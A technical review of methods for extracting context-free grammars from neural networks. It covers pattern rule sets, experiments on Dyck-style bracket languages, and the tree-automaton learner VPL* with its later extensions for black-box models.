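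The table assumes that no pattern hosts both circular and serial insertions. If one hosts both, a string can go around the circular pieces any number of times, then through a serial piece once, and then on to p₂. The table's productions allow either kind of piece but not this mixture. For such cases, the paper adds a nonterminal Eₚ for the last piece before p₂, with the productions Zₚ → Z₁ Eₚ Z₂ and Zₚ → Z₁ Cₚ Eₚ Z₂.

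### Which languages the rules can describe

According to Yellin and Weiss, pattern rule sets can express every Dyck language, including those whose brackets are regular expressions instead of single symbols, such as the sequence abc or a choice between ab and c. But their definitions seem to restrict which expressions can serve as brackets. The exit of a non-circular pattern has no outgoing transitions, so a bracket expression cannot match both a string and a longer string that begins with it. All opening brackets can occur at the same join state, so no two of them may start with the same symbol, and none may start with the same symbol as a closing bracket.

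In another respect, the class is wider than these Dyck languages, which allow any pair of brackets inside any other. A PRS has a separate rule for each combination of host and inserted piece, so it can allow some nestings and forbid others, as in the alternating language.

But a PRS cannot generate every context-free language. One exception is aⁱxbⁱ, which has a single x in the middle of every string. Suppose a PRS did generate this language. Some composite pattern in it would accept a string aʲxbʲ, and the rules would lengthen that string by inserting something at the pattern's join state. The x lies either before or after that state. If it lies before, every longer string still begins with aʲx and cannot gain any a's. If it lies after, every longer string still ends with xbʲ and cannot gain any b's. In both cases, the rules could not produce aʲ⁺¹xbʲ⁺¹.

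A PRS can, however, describe aⁿbⁿ and aⁿxbⁿ together, by allowing x as an optional insertion. Insertions only add strings to the language, so the string without the insertion stays in it. A PRS therefore cannot make a centre compulsory, so it cannot describe wxwᴿ either (where wᴿ is w reversed). These are the palindromes with a marked centre that Sun and colleagues had studied.

*Learning Realtime One-Counter Automata* (2021) describes a related method, from outside neural network research, that looks for repetition within one automaton instead of between successive ones. The learner first builds an automaton that matches the target's behaviour up to a counter limit ℓ. This takes at most (ℓ + 1)|Q| states, where |Q| is the number of states in the target. The learner then searches for a part that repeats as the counter rises, and uses it to build an automaton with an unlimited counter. Such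 an automaton can recognise aⁱxbⁱ by counting up before the x and down after it. But the learner needs the counter's value after a given string, which a network's yes-or-no output does not provide, and one counter is not enough for Dyck-2.

Palindromes without a marked centre cause a different problem. Rules that start with 00 or 11 and repeatedly insert 00 or 11 in the middle cannot generate all the even-length palindromes over 0 and 1. Inserting 00 into 00 would give the join state two transitions on 0, which the condition on insertions forbids. The same applies to 11, so the pairs must alternate, and the rules generate 00, 0110 and 010010 but never 0000. Yellin and Weiss suspect but have not proved that no PRS can describe a language whose pushdown automaton has to choose between several moves. They could let the rules build nondeterministic automata, but this can introduce ambiguity and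 would complicate the inference algorithm.

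## Results and failures on fifteen test languages

Yellin and Weiss tested their method on fifteen languages that pattern rule sets can describe. It recovered the correct grammar for ten of them, came close on one and failed on four.

For each language, the researchers wrote a weighted grammar, in which every production has a probability, and drew 10,000 strings from it. They split the strings into training and validation sets, then trained a two-layer LSTM language model with a hidden dimension of 10 until its validation loss stopped improving. The training data contained no incorrect strings. L* then ran for up to 1,000 seconds to extract a sequence of DFAs from each network. The inference algorithm dropped every pattern with fewer than two votes. The researchers compared the resulting grammar with the intended one by hand, and called it partly correct if only one or two productions were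 missing or invalid.

In the table, XⁿYⁿ means n pieces of type X followed by n pieces of type Y. Where a piece has two forms, each occurrence can take either one.

| | Language | DFAs | Patterns before voting | Patterns after voting | Votes per remaining pattern | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | aⁿbⁿ | 18 | 1 | 1 | 16 | Correct |
| L2 | XⁿYⁿ, X = a or b, Y = c or d | 16 | 1 | 1 | 14 | Correct |
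| L3 | XⁿYⁿ, X = ab or cd, Y = ef or gh | 14 | 6 | 4 | 2–4 | Incorrect |
| L4 | XⁿYⁿ, X = ab, Y = cd | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Correct |
| L5 | XⁿYⁿ, X = abc, Y = def | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | Correct |
| L6 | XⁿYⁿ, X = ab or c, Y = de or f | 22 | 9 | 4 | 3–16 | Incorrect |
| L7 | Dyck-2 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 11 | Correct |
| L8 | Dyck-3 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 2–9 | Partly correct |
| L9 | Dyck-4 | 30 | 6 | 4 | 5–8 | Correct |
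| L10 | Dyck-1 with brackets abcde and vwxyz | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Correct |
| L11 | Dyck-1, opening bracket ab or c, closing bracket de or f | 24 | 6 | 3 | 5–12 | Incorrect |
| L12 | Two kinds of bracket that must alternate | 28 | 2 | 2 | 13 | Correct |
| L13 | Dyck-1 with a, b and c allowed anywhere | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Correct |
| L14 | Dyck-2 with a, b and c allowed anywhere | 17 | 5 | 2 | 5–7 | Correct |
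| L15 | Dyck-1 with d and abc allowed anywhere | 13 | 6 | 4 | 3–6 | Incorrect |

Voting cut the total number of patterns from 61 to 35. Four of the ten correct grammars (L1, L2, L7 and L12) came from sequences in which the algorithm found no false patterns. For each of the other six, voting removed at least one false pattern. Some successes needed very little data. L10, whose brackets are five symbols long, gave only six DFAs, but three insertions of the same pattern were enough to identify its rule.

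In every correct case, exactly one pattern per pair of brackets survived the vote, and in the other five cases more did. Someone who extracts a grammar from an unfamiliar network can't use the extra patterns as a warning sign, because they don't know how many patterns to expect.

### Alternatives learned in separate steps

L3, L6 and L11 have brackets that can take two forms, at least one of them two symbols long. Yellin and Weiss inspected the DFAs for these languages and found that L* had added the alternatives at different times. In the sequence for L3, ef appeared in the seventh DFA without gh. The next DFA included gh as well, but the algorithm could not combine the two steps into a single rule.

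L2 also has alternatives, but the algorithm had no trouble with it. The difference may come from the observation table. When L* has a row for a, it also has one for b. The same endings complete both, so the rows are equal and the next DFA gets both transitions at once. In L3, however, c must be followed by d. As long as the counterexamples contain only ab, no column begins with d, so the row for c is all zeros and c appears to lead to the reject state. L* needs another counterexample to discover cd.

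The rules of a PRS cannot add a branch to an existing pattern. Under the inference steps described earlier, a gh that appears late can look like a new piece inserted between ab and ef. The resulting production would allow abghef, which is not in L3.

Voting does not remove these errors, because they are not random. A correct grammar for L11 needs only one pattern, but three remained after voting, each with at least five votes. The output is likely to contain several overlapping patterns, such as one ending in ef and another ending in gh, instead of a single pattern with a choice in it.

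### Steps that add several pieces at once

The ninth round of extraction on L3 added almost 30 states, about as many as five complete insertions, which add six states each in L3. Yellin and Weiss traced the jump to a very long counterexample and report that the algorithm inferred nothing meaningful from it. Such counterexamples can come from sampling the network's own predictions. A jump like this is easy to see in the sizes of the successive DFAs but not in the final grammar, where its only effect is that patterns have fewer votes than they should.

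The method also failed on L13 and L14 until Yellin and Weiss added the repair described earlier, which handles brackets that appear together with the loop inside them. Without this repair, the method would have recovered eight of the fifteen grammars. Yellin and Weiss had no separate set of languages on which to test the repaired algorithm.

### Nestings missing from the sequence

The grammar for Dyck-3 lacked some productions because the corresponding nestings did not appear often enough in the DFAs. With k kinds of bracket, there are k² ways to put one pair directly inside another, plus k initial rules. If each step applies one rule, a sequence that includes them all has at least k² + k DFAs, which is 12 for Dyck-3 and 20 for Dyck-4. The actual sequences had 22 and 30 DFAs, each ten more than the minimum. Only the Dyck-3 sequence missed some nestings, even though Dyck-4 has more rules,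 which suggests that chance played a part.

A missing production makes the grammar reject valid strings, but it looks just like a real restriction. The correct grammar for L12 has no production that puts round brackets directly inside round ones, because the language forbids it. If a grammar for Dyck-3 lacks the same production, the omission is an error, but the grammar's form doesn't show this. A membership query can reveal the error if the network accepts (()) and the grammar rejects it.

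### A fault carried from the automata into the grammar

In L15, the symbol d and the sequence abc may appear anywhere between brackets. For example, (abc()())d belongs to the language, but a(bc()())d does not. The extracted DFAs instead required a d between every pair of brackets, so the grammar did too. The grammar correctly made abc optional, but it also contained patterns with unbalanced brackets because of errors in the DFAs.

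A compulsory d is harder to notice in a grammar than unbalanced brackets because it looks like an ordinary rule. Yellin and Weiss attribute the fault to noise in the network, but they could not explain why the d became compulsory. If the network rejected strings without the d, the grammar described it accurately on this point and was "incorrect" only because the network had not learned the intended language. If the network accepted them, the extraction introduced the error.

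### The trade-off in the vote threshold

No single vote threshold suits all fifteen languages. The Dyck-3 grammar contained one wrong production, which came from a false pattern that occurred twice. This production disappeared when Yellin and Weiss required three votes. The same threshold would have removed the entire L13 grammar, because its only pattern has two votes. A threshold of four would also have removed the L10 grammar, while even a threshold of five would have kept the surplus patterns in L11.

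A fixed threshold is part of the problem because it ignores the length of the sequence. The false pattern in Dyck-3 got two votes in 21 steps, while the correct one in L13 got two votes in eight. Requiring at least two votes and at least one vote for every eight steps would remove the false Dyck-3 pattern and keep all the patterns in the ten correct grammars. However, this rule is based on hindsight, and it would not help with L11, where the wrong patterns are frequent.

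### How strong the evidence is

Yellin and Weiss trained one network per language and used one sequence of DFAs from each. A single success is weak evidence of reliability, because a method that usually fails can still succeed once. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) used ten networks and 130 extracted DFAs per grammar, so it could report how often the extraction was perfect.

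Results probably vary widely between runs. Dave and colleagues applied L* to networks trained from ten random starting points on Dyck-2, 3, 6 and 8. For GRUs and one other type of network, the accuracy of the extracted DFAs often had a standard deviation of 16 to 22 percentage points. They also noticed that the result depended heavily on the first counterexamples, especially for Dyck languages. They evaluated individual DFAs rather than how a sequence of DFAs grows, but a different first counterexample can also change the sequence that the rules come from.

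The networks were very small, and no language had more than ten symbols. Small networks are not necessarily a weakness, since the method relies on shallow nesting and, as Yellin and Weiss argue, can find the right grammar even if the network generalises poorly. The Dyck-4 result fits this argument. In the hand-built LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues, 10 hidden units handle Dyck-4 only up to depth 2, though a trained network with two layers may manage more. The experiment does not show whether L* would produce equally regular sequences with larger networks or alphabets.

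The choice of languages also favours the method, because a PRS can express all fifteen. The experiment therefore measures how often the algorithm finds a rule set that is known to exist. It does not include a language such as aⁱxbⁱ, which no PRS can express, so it does not show whether the algorithm would return nothing for such a language or a plausible but wrong grammar.

The researchers also did not compare their method with learning a grammar directly from strings, without a network. In *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*, Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025) tried direct learning on 13 similar languages, using about 5,000 labelled strings for each, and learned seven of them perfectly. Their task was easier in some ways, because their algorithm was given incorrect strings as well as correct ones and was told in advance which symbols open and close a nested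 structure. Still, their result shows that recovering a small bracket grammar is not by itself evidence that the grammar came from something particular to the network.

### Combining several networks

The main improvement Yellin and Weiss propose is to keep the rules that recur across several networks, which could even have different architectures. This should work well against random errors and omissions. Suppose five runs are independent, and each has an 80% chance of finding a correct rule and a 20% chance of producing a particular false one. A majority vote would then keep the correct rule 94% of the time and the false one 6% of the time.

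It would help less with L3, L6 and L11, because L* is likely to split long alternatives in every run. For those languages, the inference algorithm would have to recognise that a later step completes an earlier pattern, which Yellin and Weiss also list as future work.

Combining networks also changes what the grammar explains. Voting would discard any rule that only one network has learned, including a mistake, so the grammar would describe what the networks have in common and probably come closer to the intended language. To explain a particular network, it would make more sense to extract several sequences from that network, for example by starting L* with different counterexamples.

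No one seems to have replicated the experiment or repeated it with several networks since 2021, although the materials are public. The tech-srl code trains a network on each language, extracts the DFAs and infers the rules. The original DFAs can be downloaded, and Yellin and Weiss also provided a link to the trained networks, so one could still check whether the L15 network accepts. Later research on extracting grammars has taken a different approach. *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021) infers a grammar through automata that read trees, and da Silva and Yovine build on that method instead of on the growth of successive DFAs.

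## Learning a grammar directly when the brackets are known

Yellin and Weiss's algorithm has to work out which parts of a string act as brackets, and it fails when L* adds those parts in an awkward order. A second query-based method avoids this problem by having the user specify the brackets before learning starts, sorting the alphabet into opening, closing and neutral symbols. Barbot, Bollig and colleagues presented the method in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning*, and da Silva and Yovine call it VPL*.

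The sorting makes a hard learning problem manageable. Fisman, Nitay and Ziv-Ukelson explain in *Learning of Structurally Unambiguous Probabilistic Grammars* (2023) that learning context-free grammars from membership and equivalence queries alone is as hard as certain problems in cryptography with no known fast algorithm. In 1988 Yasubumi Sakakibara got around this by extending L* to queries about strings with extra parentheses that show the derivation tree, such as ((ab)c). His algorithm learns a grammar in polynomial time.

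A trained network classifies plain strings, so it can't distinguish ((ab)c) from (a(bc)) and can't be used to answer queries about trees. But if every symbol has a fixed role, each string has only one possible nesting, and the network's classification of the string also answers the query about its tree.

### Visibly pushdown languages

This works for the visibly pushdown languages, a class that Alur and Madhusudan first described in 2004 and defined in *Visibly Pushdown Languages* (2005). A visibly pushdown automaton must push one item onto its stack at every opening symbol, pop one at every closing symbol, and leave the stack alone at every neutral symbol. Its rules determine which item it pushes and which state it enters next, but the input alone determines the height of the stack. A language is visibly pushdown for a given division of the alphabet into opening, closing and neutral symbols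 if some automaton of this kind accepts exactly its strings.

Alur and Madhusudan developed the class for checking computer programs, where an opening symbol stands for a procedure call and a closing symbol for its return. Their definition allows unmatched symbols because some calls never return. VPL* is limited to *well-formed* strings, in which every opening symbol is paired with a closing symbol and vice versa. The kind of bracket does not matter, so (} is well formed even though it is not in Dyck-2.

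Whether a language is visibly pushdown can depend on how its symbols are sorted. If a opens and b closes, aⁿbⁿ is visibly pushdown and bⁿaⁿ is not. The set of all strings with equally many a's and b's, in any order, is not visibly pushdown under any sorting. Regular languages are visibly pushdown under every sorting, since the automaton can ignore what is on its stack.

Barbot and colleagues point out that palindromes are not visibly pushdown. In the palindromes aⁿcaⁿ, for example, a must have the same effect on the stack in both halves. If a is an opening symbol, the automaton pushes in both halves and can pop at most one item, at the c. If a is closing or neutral, the automaton pushes nothing while it reads the a's. Either way, it can't compare the lengths of the two halves any better than a finite automaton could.

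Alur and Madhusudan prove that every context-free language becomes visibly pushdown if each symbol is labelled with what a pushdown automaton does with its stack at that point. In a palindrome, the letters of the first half would carry the label "opening" and those of the second half "closing". But a network trained on ordinary palindromes has no such labels in its input, and adding them would reveal where the middle is.

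Visibly pushdown languages and Yellin and Weiss's pattern rule sets overlap, but neither class contains the other. No pattern rule set can describe aⁱxbⁱ, which is visibly pushdown if a opens, b closes and x is neutral. A pattern rule set can describe (ab)ⁿ(ba)ⁿ, with ab as the opening bracket and ba as the closing one, but no sorting of a and b into opening, closing and neutral letters makes this language visibly pushdown. If one letter opens and the other closes, the stack never holds more than two items. Under any other sorting, the automaton never pops anything it has pushed.

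### What the restriction makes possible

Alur and Madhusudan compare visibly pushdown languages with the regular languages, the context-free languages and the deterministic context-free languages, whose pushdown automata have at most one possible move at each step. In the table, "yes" under the first three headings means the operation always gives a language in the same class. The last two columns show whether an algorithm can decide if two automata accept the same language, and if one accepts everything the other does.

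| Class | Union | Intersection | Complement | Same language? | Inclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Yes | Yes | Yes | Decidable | Decidable |
| Visibly pushdown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Decidable | Decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | No | No | Yes | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Context-free | Yes | No | No | Undecidable | Undecidable |

To intersect two visibly pushdown languages, one runs both automata at once on a single stack. The automata always push and pop at the same time, so each stack item can be a pair with one half for each. This method fails for context-free languages in general. For example, aⁿbⁿcᵐ and aᵐbⁿcⁿ are both context-free, but their intersection is aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is not. No single sorting of the symbols suits both languages, because b must close in the first and open in the second.

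To build the complement, one converts the automaton into a deterministic one and then swaps its accepting and rejecting states. The conversion can turn n states into about 2^(n²), which is 512 for three states and over 33 million for five. The first language is included in the second if its intersection with the complement of the second is empty, and an algorithm can check emptiness in time proportional to n³.

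With these results, a computer can check whether an extracted grammar is equivalent to the intended one and, if it is not, find a string on which they differ. Yellin and Weiss made this comparison by hand. The results do not help to compare a grammar with the network, because the network is not available as a visibly pushdown automaton. For that comparison, VPL* still has to search for counterexamples.

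### From strings to trees

VPL* represents each well-formed string as a tree. Da Silva and Yovine give the encoding φ as three rules, in which □ is an empty leaf:

1. φ(ε) = □, for the empty string.
2. φ(cw) = c(φ(w)), if c is neutral.
3. φ(a w₁ b w₂) = a(φ(w₁), b(φ(w₂))), if a is an opening symbol and b is its closing partner.

In the third rule, w₁ is the part nested between the two partners and w₂ is everything after them. An opening symbol therefore has two branches. The left one holds w₁, and the right one holds the closing partner followed by w₂.

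In aabb, the first a and the last b are partners, so w₁ is ab and w₂ is empty. The third rule gives a(φ(ab), b(□)). Applying it again to ab, where both parts are empty, gives a(□, b(□)). The whole tree is a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)):

```
        a
       / \
      a   b
     / \   \
    □   b   □
         \
          □
```

The string abab has the same letters but becomes a(□, b(a(□, b(□)))). The second pair is in the right branch because it follows the first pair instead of sitting inside it. One can recover a string from its tree by writing down each node before its branches, taking the left branch before the right one, and skipping the empty leaves.

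A *tree automaton* assigns a state to each leaf of a tree, then works upwards, computing the state of every other node from the node's symbol and the states of its children. It accepts the tree if the root's state is an accepting one. Alur and Madhusudan prove, for a nearly identical encoding, that a language is visibly pushdown exactly when some tree automaton accepts the trees of its strings and no others. For a general context-free language, the trees depend on the choice of grammar, so there is no single set of trees to learn.

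### Learning a tree automaton from queries

The learner works like L*, but its observation table has trees for rows and *contexts* for columns. A context is a tree with one leaf replaced by a gap, written ∗ here. An entry is 1 if putting the row's tree into the column's gap gives a tree that encodes a string the network accepts. The learner tells two trees apart by putting both into the same gap, just as L* tells two beginnings apart by adding the same ending to both.

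Many trees do not encode any string. For example, b(□) has a closing symbol with no matching opening symbol. VPL* answers "no" to a membership query about such a tree without running the network. It still needs these trees in its table because they occur as branches of larger trees that do encode strings.

Suppose a network accepts exactly Dyck-1, including the empty string, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one. The table starts with □ as its only upper row and ∗ as its only context. The lower part contains b(□) and a(□, □), the trees that one more symbol can build from □. The entry for □ is 1 because the network accepts the empty string, and the entry for b(□) is 0. No upper row has the entry 0, so the learner moves b(□) to the upper part, as L* would.

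The first automaton has two states, one for accepted trees and one for all others. It classifies every well-formed string correctly. But it also accepts a(□, a(□, □)), which encodes no string, because it has put a(□, □) and b(□) in the same state. If the learner receives this tree as a counterexample, it replaces the inner a(□, □) with b(□). The result is the tree for ab, which the network accepts. The surrounding context a(□, ∗) therefore distinguishes the two trees, and the learner adds it as a column:

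| Tree | Symbols in order | ∗ | a(□, ∗) |
|---|---|---|---|
| □ | (none) | 1 | 0 |
| b(□) | b | 0 | 1 |
| a(□, b(□)) | ab | 1 | 0 |
| a(□, □) | a | 0 | 0 |
| b(b(□)) | bb | 0 | 0 |
| a(b(□), □) | ab | 0 | 0 |
| a(b(□), b(□)) | abb | 0 | 0 |

The tree a(b(□), □) gets a 0 even though its symbols spell ab, because the encoding of ab is a(□, b(□)). The table now has three different rows, and each becomes a state. Trees with the row 1 0 encode balanced strings, and we can call their state B. Trees with the row 0 1 consist of a closing bracket followed by a balanced string, and we can call their state C. The row 0 0 belongs to trees that no context can complete, and their state is a dead end. The transitions follow from the table:

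□ → B
b(B) → C
a(B, C) → B

Every other combination leads to the dead state. On the tree for aabb, the automaton gives each empty leaf the state B and each b the state C. The inner a then has branches in states B and C, so it gets B, and so does the outer a. B is the accepting state, so the automaton accepts the string.

Dead states make the table much larger, because the learner has to try each opening symbol with every pair of upper trees. With □ and b(□) as the upper trees, the learner can build six trees by adding one more symbol. With a(□, □) as a third upper tree, it can build 12. VPL* also builds on a 2007 version of the learner by Frank Drewes and Johanna Högberg, which avoids dead states.

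Unlike L*, the tree learner can finish on Dyck-1, since a tree automaton with two useful states handles every nesting depth. Knowing the brackets also helps when learning from a fixed set of examples. Given a few labelled strings for the language (ⁿ)ⁿ, Muškardin and Burgstaller's learner produced a model of size three, while a standard DFA learner produced one of size five.

### Reading the grammar off the automaton

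Each state becomes a nonterminal, and the start symbol can turn into any accepting one. The productions then come from three kinds of transition:

| In the tree automaton | In the grammar |
|---|---|
| □ → X | X → ε |
| c(Y) → X, with c neutral | X → c Y |
| b(Z) → W and a(Y, W) → X | X → a Y b Z |

The last row combines two transitions into one production, so that each opening symbol appears together with its partner. In the Dyck-1 automaton, □ → B gives B → ε, while b(B) → C and a(B, C) → B together give B → a B b B. The state C needs no productions of its own. The complete grammar is

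B → a B b B | ε.

A grammar whose productions all have these three forms is a visibly pushdown grammar restricted to well-formed strings. Alur and Madhusudan also allow productions for unmatched symbols. A grammar read off a deterministic tree automaton gives each string exactly one derivation tree, because the automaton can label the encoded string in only one way.

For aⁱxbⁱ with i ≥ 0, the automaton has the transitions □ → E, x(E) → X, b(E) → C and a(X, C) → X, with X as the accepting state. They give

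X → a X b E | x E
E → ε,

in which the x in the middle is compulsory, which a pattern rule set could not ensure.

VPL* extracts the grammar from the last automaton alone, so it should avoid the problem that Yellin and Weiss's method has with brackets that can take two forms. A form discovered late adds transitions to the tree automaton, and the order in which transitions were added does not affect the grammar. VPL* also needs no vote threshold.

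A network's mistakes on deeply nested strings can still complicate the grammar. Suppose a network classifies Dyck-2 strings correctly up to depth 10 and rejects everything deeper. A tree automaton for this language needs only 31 states besides the dead state, against the DFA's 2,047. Eleven are for balanced strings of depth 0 to 10, and each of the two closing brackets needs another ten to record the depth of what follows it. Ten are enough because depths 0 and 1 can share a state, since the bracket pair already has a depth of at least 1. The tree automaton is much smaller because it checks each pair of brackets at a single node, so it doesn't have to store the whole stack.

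The grammar for this network is harder to read than its automaton. It needs one production for the empty string and one for each combination of bracket type, depth inside the pair (0 to 9) and depth after it (0 to 10), for a total of 221. Dyck-2 without a depth limit needs only three. VPL* returns the three-production grammar if its search for counterexamples never goes beyond depth 10. With a deeper search, the grammar describes the network more faithfully but is much longer.

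### Searching for counterexamples

Barbot and colleagues test whether a grammar agrees with the network by combining random sampling with A*, an algorithm that uses a score to decide which option to explore next. According to da Silva and Yovine, the A* part searches over the network's internal state. The test therefore requires access to the RNN's internals, whereas membership queries need only its yes-or-no output.

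Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, describe a similar search in more detail. All nine of the researchers behind VPL* worked on that paper too. The search starts from the empty string and extends strings by one symbol at a time. The network gives each string w a value v(w) and accepts it if the value is above 0.5. The search prefers strings with a high score

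f(w) = 1 / |v(w) − 0.5|.

A string with the value 0.48 scores 50, and one with the value 0.9 scores 2.5. The search therefore concentrates on strings that the network neither clearly accepts nor clearly rejects, on the assumption that adding a few symbols may make the network accept them.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared this search with two alternatives, but for DFAs rather than grammars. They trained 30 LSTMs on random regular languages and wrote 138 specifications, each a DFA for the strings a network was allowed to accept. They then looked for strings a network accepted but its specification did not allow, with a limit of 300 seconds per run.

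| Source of test strings | Average time | Specifications with a mistake found | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 89 s | 94 | 14,647 |
| Strings generated from the current DFA | 37.6 s | 109 | 12,857 |
| Search guided by the network's values | 176.6 s | 30 | 34,260 |

The guided search did worst on all three measures. The researchers attribute this to the score, which did not steer the search towards likely mistakes, and think a better score could help. Bracket languages may be even harder for this score. Every balanced string begins with an unbalanced one, and a well-trained network should firmly reject ((( even though three more symbols would complete it. The search would then tend to postpone the beginnings that lead to deep nesting. Random sampling rarely produces deeply nested balanced strings either.

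The 2022 paper also shows how a specification can guide extraction. Before testing a DFA against the network, the procedure checks whether the DFA violates the specification, and if so runs the network on the offending string. With a ten-minute limit, this found mistakes for 109 specifications in 21 seconds on average, while extracting a full DFA before checking it found mistakes for only 30 and took 444 seconds.

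These specifications could not express nesting exactly because they were finite automata. For XML documents, Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest a rule that every opening tag must have a closing tag of the same name somewhere after it. This rule permits a document with two opening author tags and only one closing tag. Inclusion is decidable for visibly pushdown languages, so the same procedure could check an extracted visibly pushdown grammar against the exact nesting rule.

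### Evidence from trained networks

Barbot and colleagues evaluated VPL* on a set of RNNs from the literature and described the results as good but preliminary. Da Silva and Yovine count 15 target languages in that evaluation. They describe their 2026 implementation as the first public one, so for five years anyone who wanted to rerun the method had to program it from scratch. Their version replaces the A* search with random sampling of trees. This lets it work on any kind of network, but its results don't show how well the A* search performs.

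It is also unclear whether learning through trees is the most efficient approach. Other algorithms, such as one by Malte Isberner, learn visibly pushdown automata directly. When a conference participant asked about them in 2021, the VPL* researchers replied that they had not yet compared the approaches in practice. They thought that the direct algorithms were probably suitable for RNNs too and might need fewer queries for some languages, because their automaton could be smaller than the tree automaton. Visibly pushdown languages do not always have a unique smallest automaton, so a comparison of sizes would have to specify which automaton each algorithm is meant to learn.

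Another participant asked about even linear languages, whose grammar rules add the same number of symbols on each side of a single nonterminal. This class includes the palindromes but not the Dyck languages. Barbot and colleagues suggested that combining learning techniques for the two classes might yield algorithms for richer grammars.

VPL* depends on the user sorting the symbols correctly. Suppose a network has learned aⁿbⁿ perfectly, but the user declares b as opening and a as closing. Then no string in the language is well formed. VPL* queries the network only on strings such as ba and bbaa, all of which the network rejects, and returns a grammar that generates nothing. If the user instead declares both symbols neutral, the trees don't branch, and VPL* never finishes, for the same reason that L* on strings doesn't.

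Even a correct sorting of the symbols can supply much of the grammar that is meant to come from the network. In Dyck-1 every well-formed string belongs to the language, so VPL* would extract the same grammar from a perfect network and from one that accepts every string. Dyck-2 is a better test because the learner needs the network's answers to find out which brackets match. It knows from the sorting that ( opens and } closes, but not that the two don't form a pair.

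## Extracting from any black-box model, and testing strings outside the grammar class

VPL* originally needed access to a recurrent network's hidden state to search for counterexamples. Da Silva and Yovine (2026) replaced that search with a random test that needs only yes-or-no answers for whole strings, so their version also works on transformers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead turns transformers into weighted automata and certifies the result with a black-box test. Da Silva and Yovine also noticed that VPL* never runs the network on unbalanced strings, so its grammar can't show that the network accepts some of them.

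The search is weaker without access to the hidden state. Weiss and colleagues found that random strings reached much shallower nesting than their hidden-state search did. Depth matters less for a tree learner, which can cover every depth of Dyck-1 with one small automaton, but random testing can still miss rare mistakes.

### Random trees as an equivalence test

To check a proposed tree automaton, da Silva and Yovine draw random trees and compare the automaton's answer on each one with the answer to a membership query. The i-th check uses

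n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

trees. This is the formula that Mayr used for strings, with ε as the tolerated error and δ as the accepted risk. With both at 0.005, the check takes about 1,060 trees at i = 0 and 139 more for each later query.

As in Mayr's test, the total risk of accepting a worse automaton stays below δ if the count starts at i = 1. If it starts at i = 0, the limit is 2δ, or 1% in this example. Some of the reported runs used fewer membership queries in total than the 1,199 trees required at i = 1, which suggests that the count starts at 0.

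The guarantee holds only for the distribution that the trees are sampled from, which da Silva and Yovine assume to be uniform, and not for the strings that a user would type or that a training set contains. Uniform sampling also rarely produces the strings that the grammar describes. With one opening and one closing bracket, there are about 1.13 billion trees with at most five steps from the root to a leaf, and only 22 of them encode well-formed strings. If the target were Dyck-1, an automaton that rejected everything would be wrong on just those 22 trees and would almost certainly pass a test on sampled trees. The learner probably finds the right grammar anyway because it systematically tries the smallest trees when it fills in its observation table.

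### Three classes of tree

To find out what VPL* hides by automatically answering "no" for trees that encode no string, da Silva and Yovine read off each tree's symbols, taking every node before its branches, and sort the trees into three classes. In these examples, a is the opening bracket and b the closing one:

| Class | Definition | Example | Symbols in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The tree encodes a well-formed string | a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)) | aabb |
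| B | The tree encodes no string, but its symbols spell a well-formed one | a(a(b(□), □), b(□)) | aabb |
| C | The tree's symbols spell a string that is not well formed | a(a(□, b(□)), □) | aab |

The automatic "no" does no harm in class B, because the learner can ask about the same string through its class A tree. For example, nine trees spell aabb. One is the class A tree that encodes it, and the other eight belong to class B.

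VPL* automatically answers "no" for trees in class C, without running the network. All five trees for the string aab are in class C, so VPL* never runs the network on aab and returns the same grammar whether or not the network accepts it.

### The detector and the hybrid policy

Da Silva and Yovine's first remedy is a detector that runs alongside VPL*. Whenever the learner queries a class C tree, the detector runs the network on the tree's string and records the result. They call each test a *probe*, and a probe that the network accepts a *witness*. The detector also records whether a witness has too many closing brackets, too many opening brackets or some other fault. The learner still receives the answer "no", so the grammar stays the same. The detector adds only one run of the network per class C query.

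If the detector finds even one witness, VPL* cannot describe the network's language exactly, because its grammars generate only well-formed strings. Finding none does not rule out witnesses, because the detector tries only the strings that the learner happens to reach.

Da Silva and Yovine call the original VPL* rule, which answers "no" for trees in both class B and class C, the *gated policy*. The *hybrid policy* keeps the automatic "no" for class B but gives the learner the network's real answer for class C. Accepted unbalanced strings then become rows in the observation table and affect the automaton.

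It might seem simpler to use the network's real answer for every tree. Da Silva and Yovine reject this because class B trees would fill the table with duplicates and force the learner to separate states that belong together. For Dyck-1 the learner would in fact never finish. Consider a chain of m opening brackets, each in the right branch of the one before, followed by n closing brackets:

a(□, a(□, … b(b(… □)))).

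Its symbols form the string aᵐbⁿ, which the network accepts exactly when m = n. The automaton would need a different state for every n, just as a DFA would to recognize aⁿbⁿ.

The same chain is also a problem for the hybrid policy. According to da Silva and Yovine, the hybrid learner is guaranteed to finish if some tree automaton accepts a set of trees whose strings are exactly the target language. This condition seems insufficient. A network that accepts every string meets it, because a tree automaton can accept every tree. But for this network the hybrid policy returns "no" when m = n ≥ 2, which puts the chain in class B, and "yes" when m ≠ n, which puts it in class C. No finite tree automaton can reproduce these answers for all m and n, so the learner stops only when a random check happens to find no disagreement.

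The hybrid policy is also why Da Silva and Yovine sample trees instead of strings. Under the gated policy, one could sample well-formed strings and convert each into its only encoding, which would concentrate the test on the strings that the grammar describes. But an unbalanced string has no such encoding, and several trees may spell it. They sample trees under both policies to keep the comparison fair.

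### Tests on eighteen targets

Da Silva and Yovine compared the two policies on 18 targets and presented the results as work in progress at the International Conference on Grammatical Inference (ICGI) in October 2026. ICGI's *Call for papers* describes the work-in-progress category as a place for unfinished ideas. These submissions get a light review and do not appear in the proceedings.

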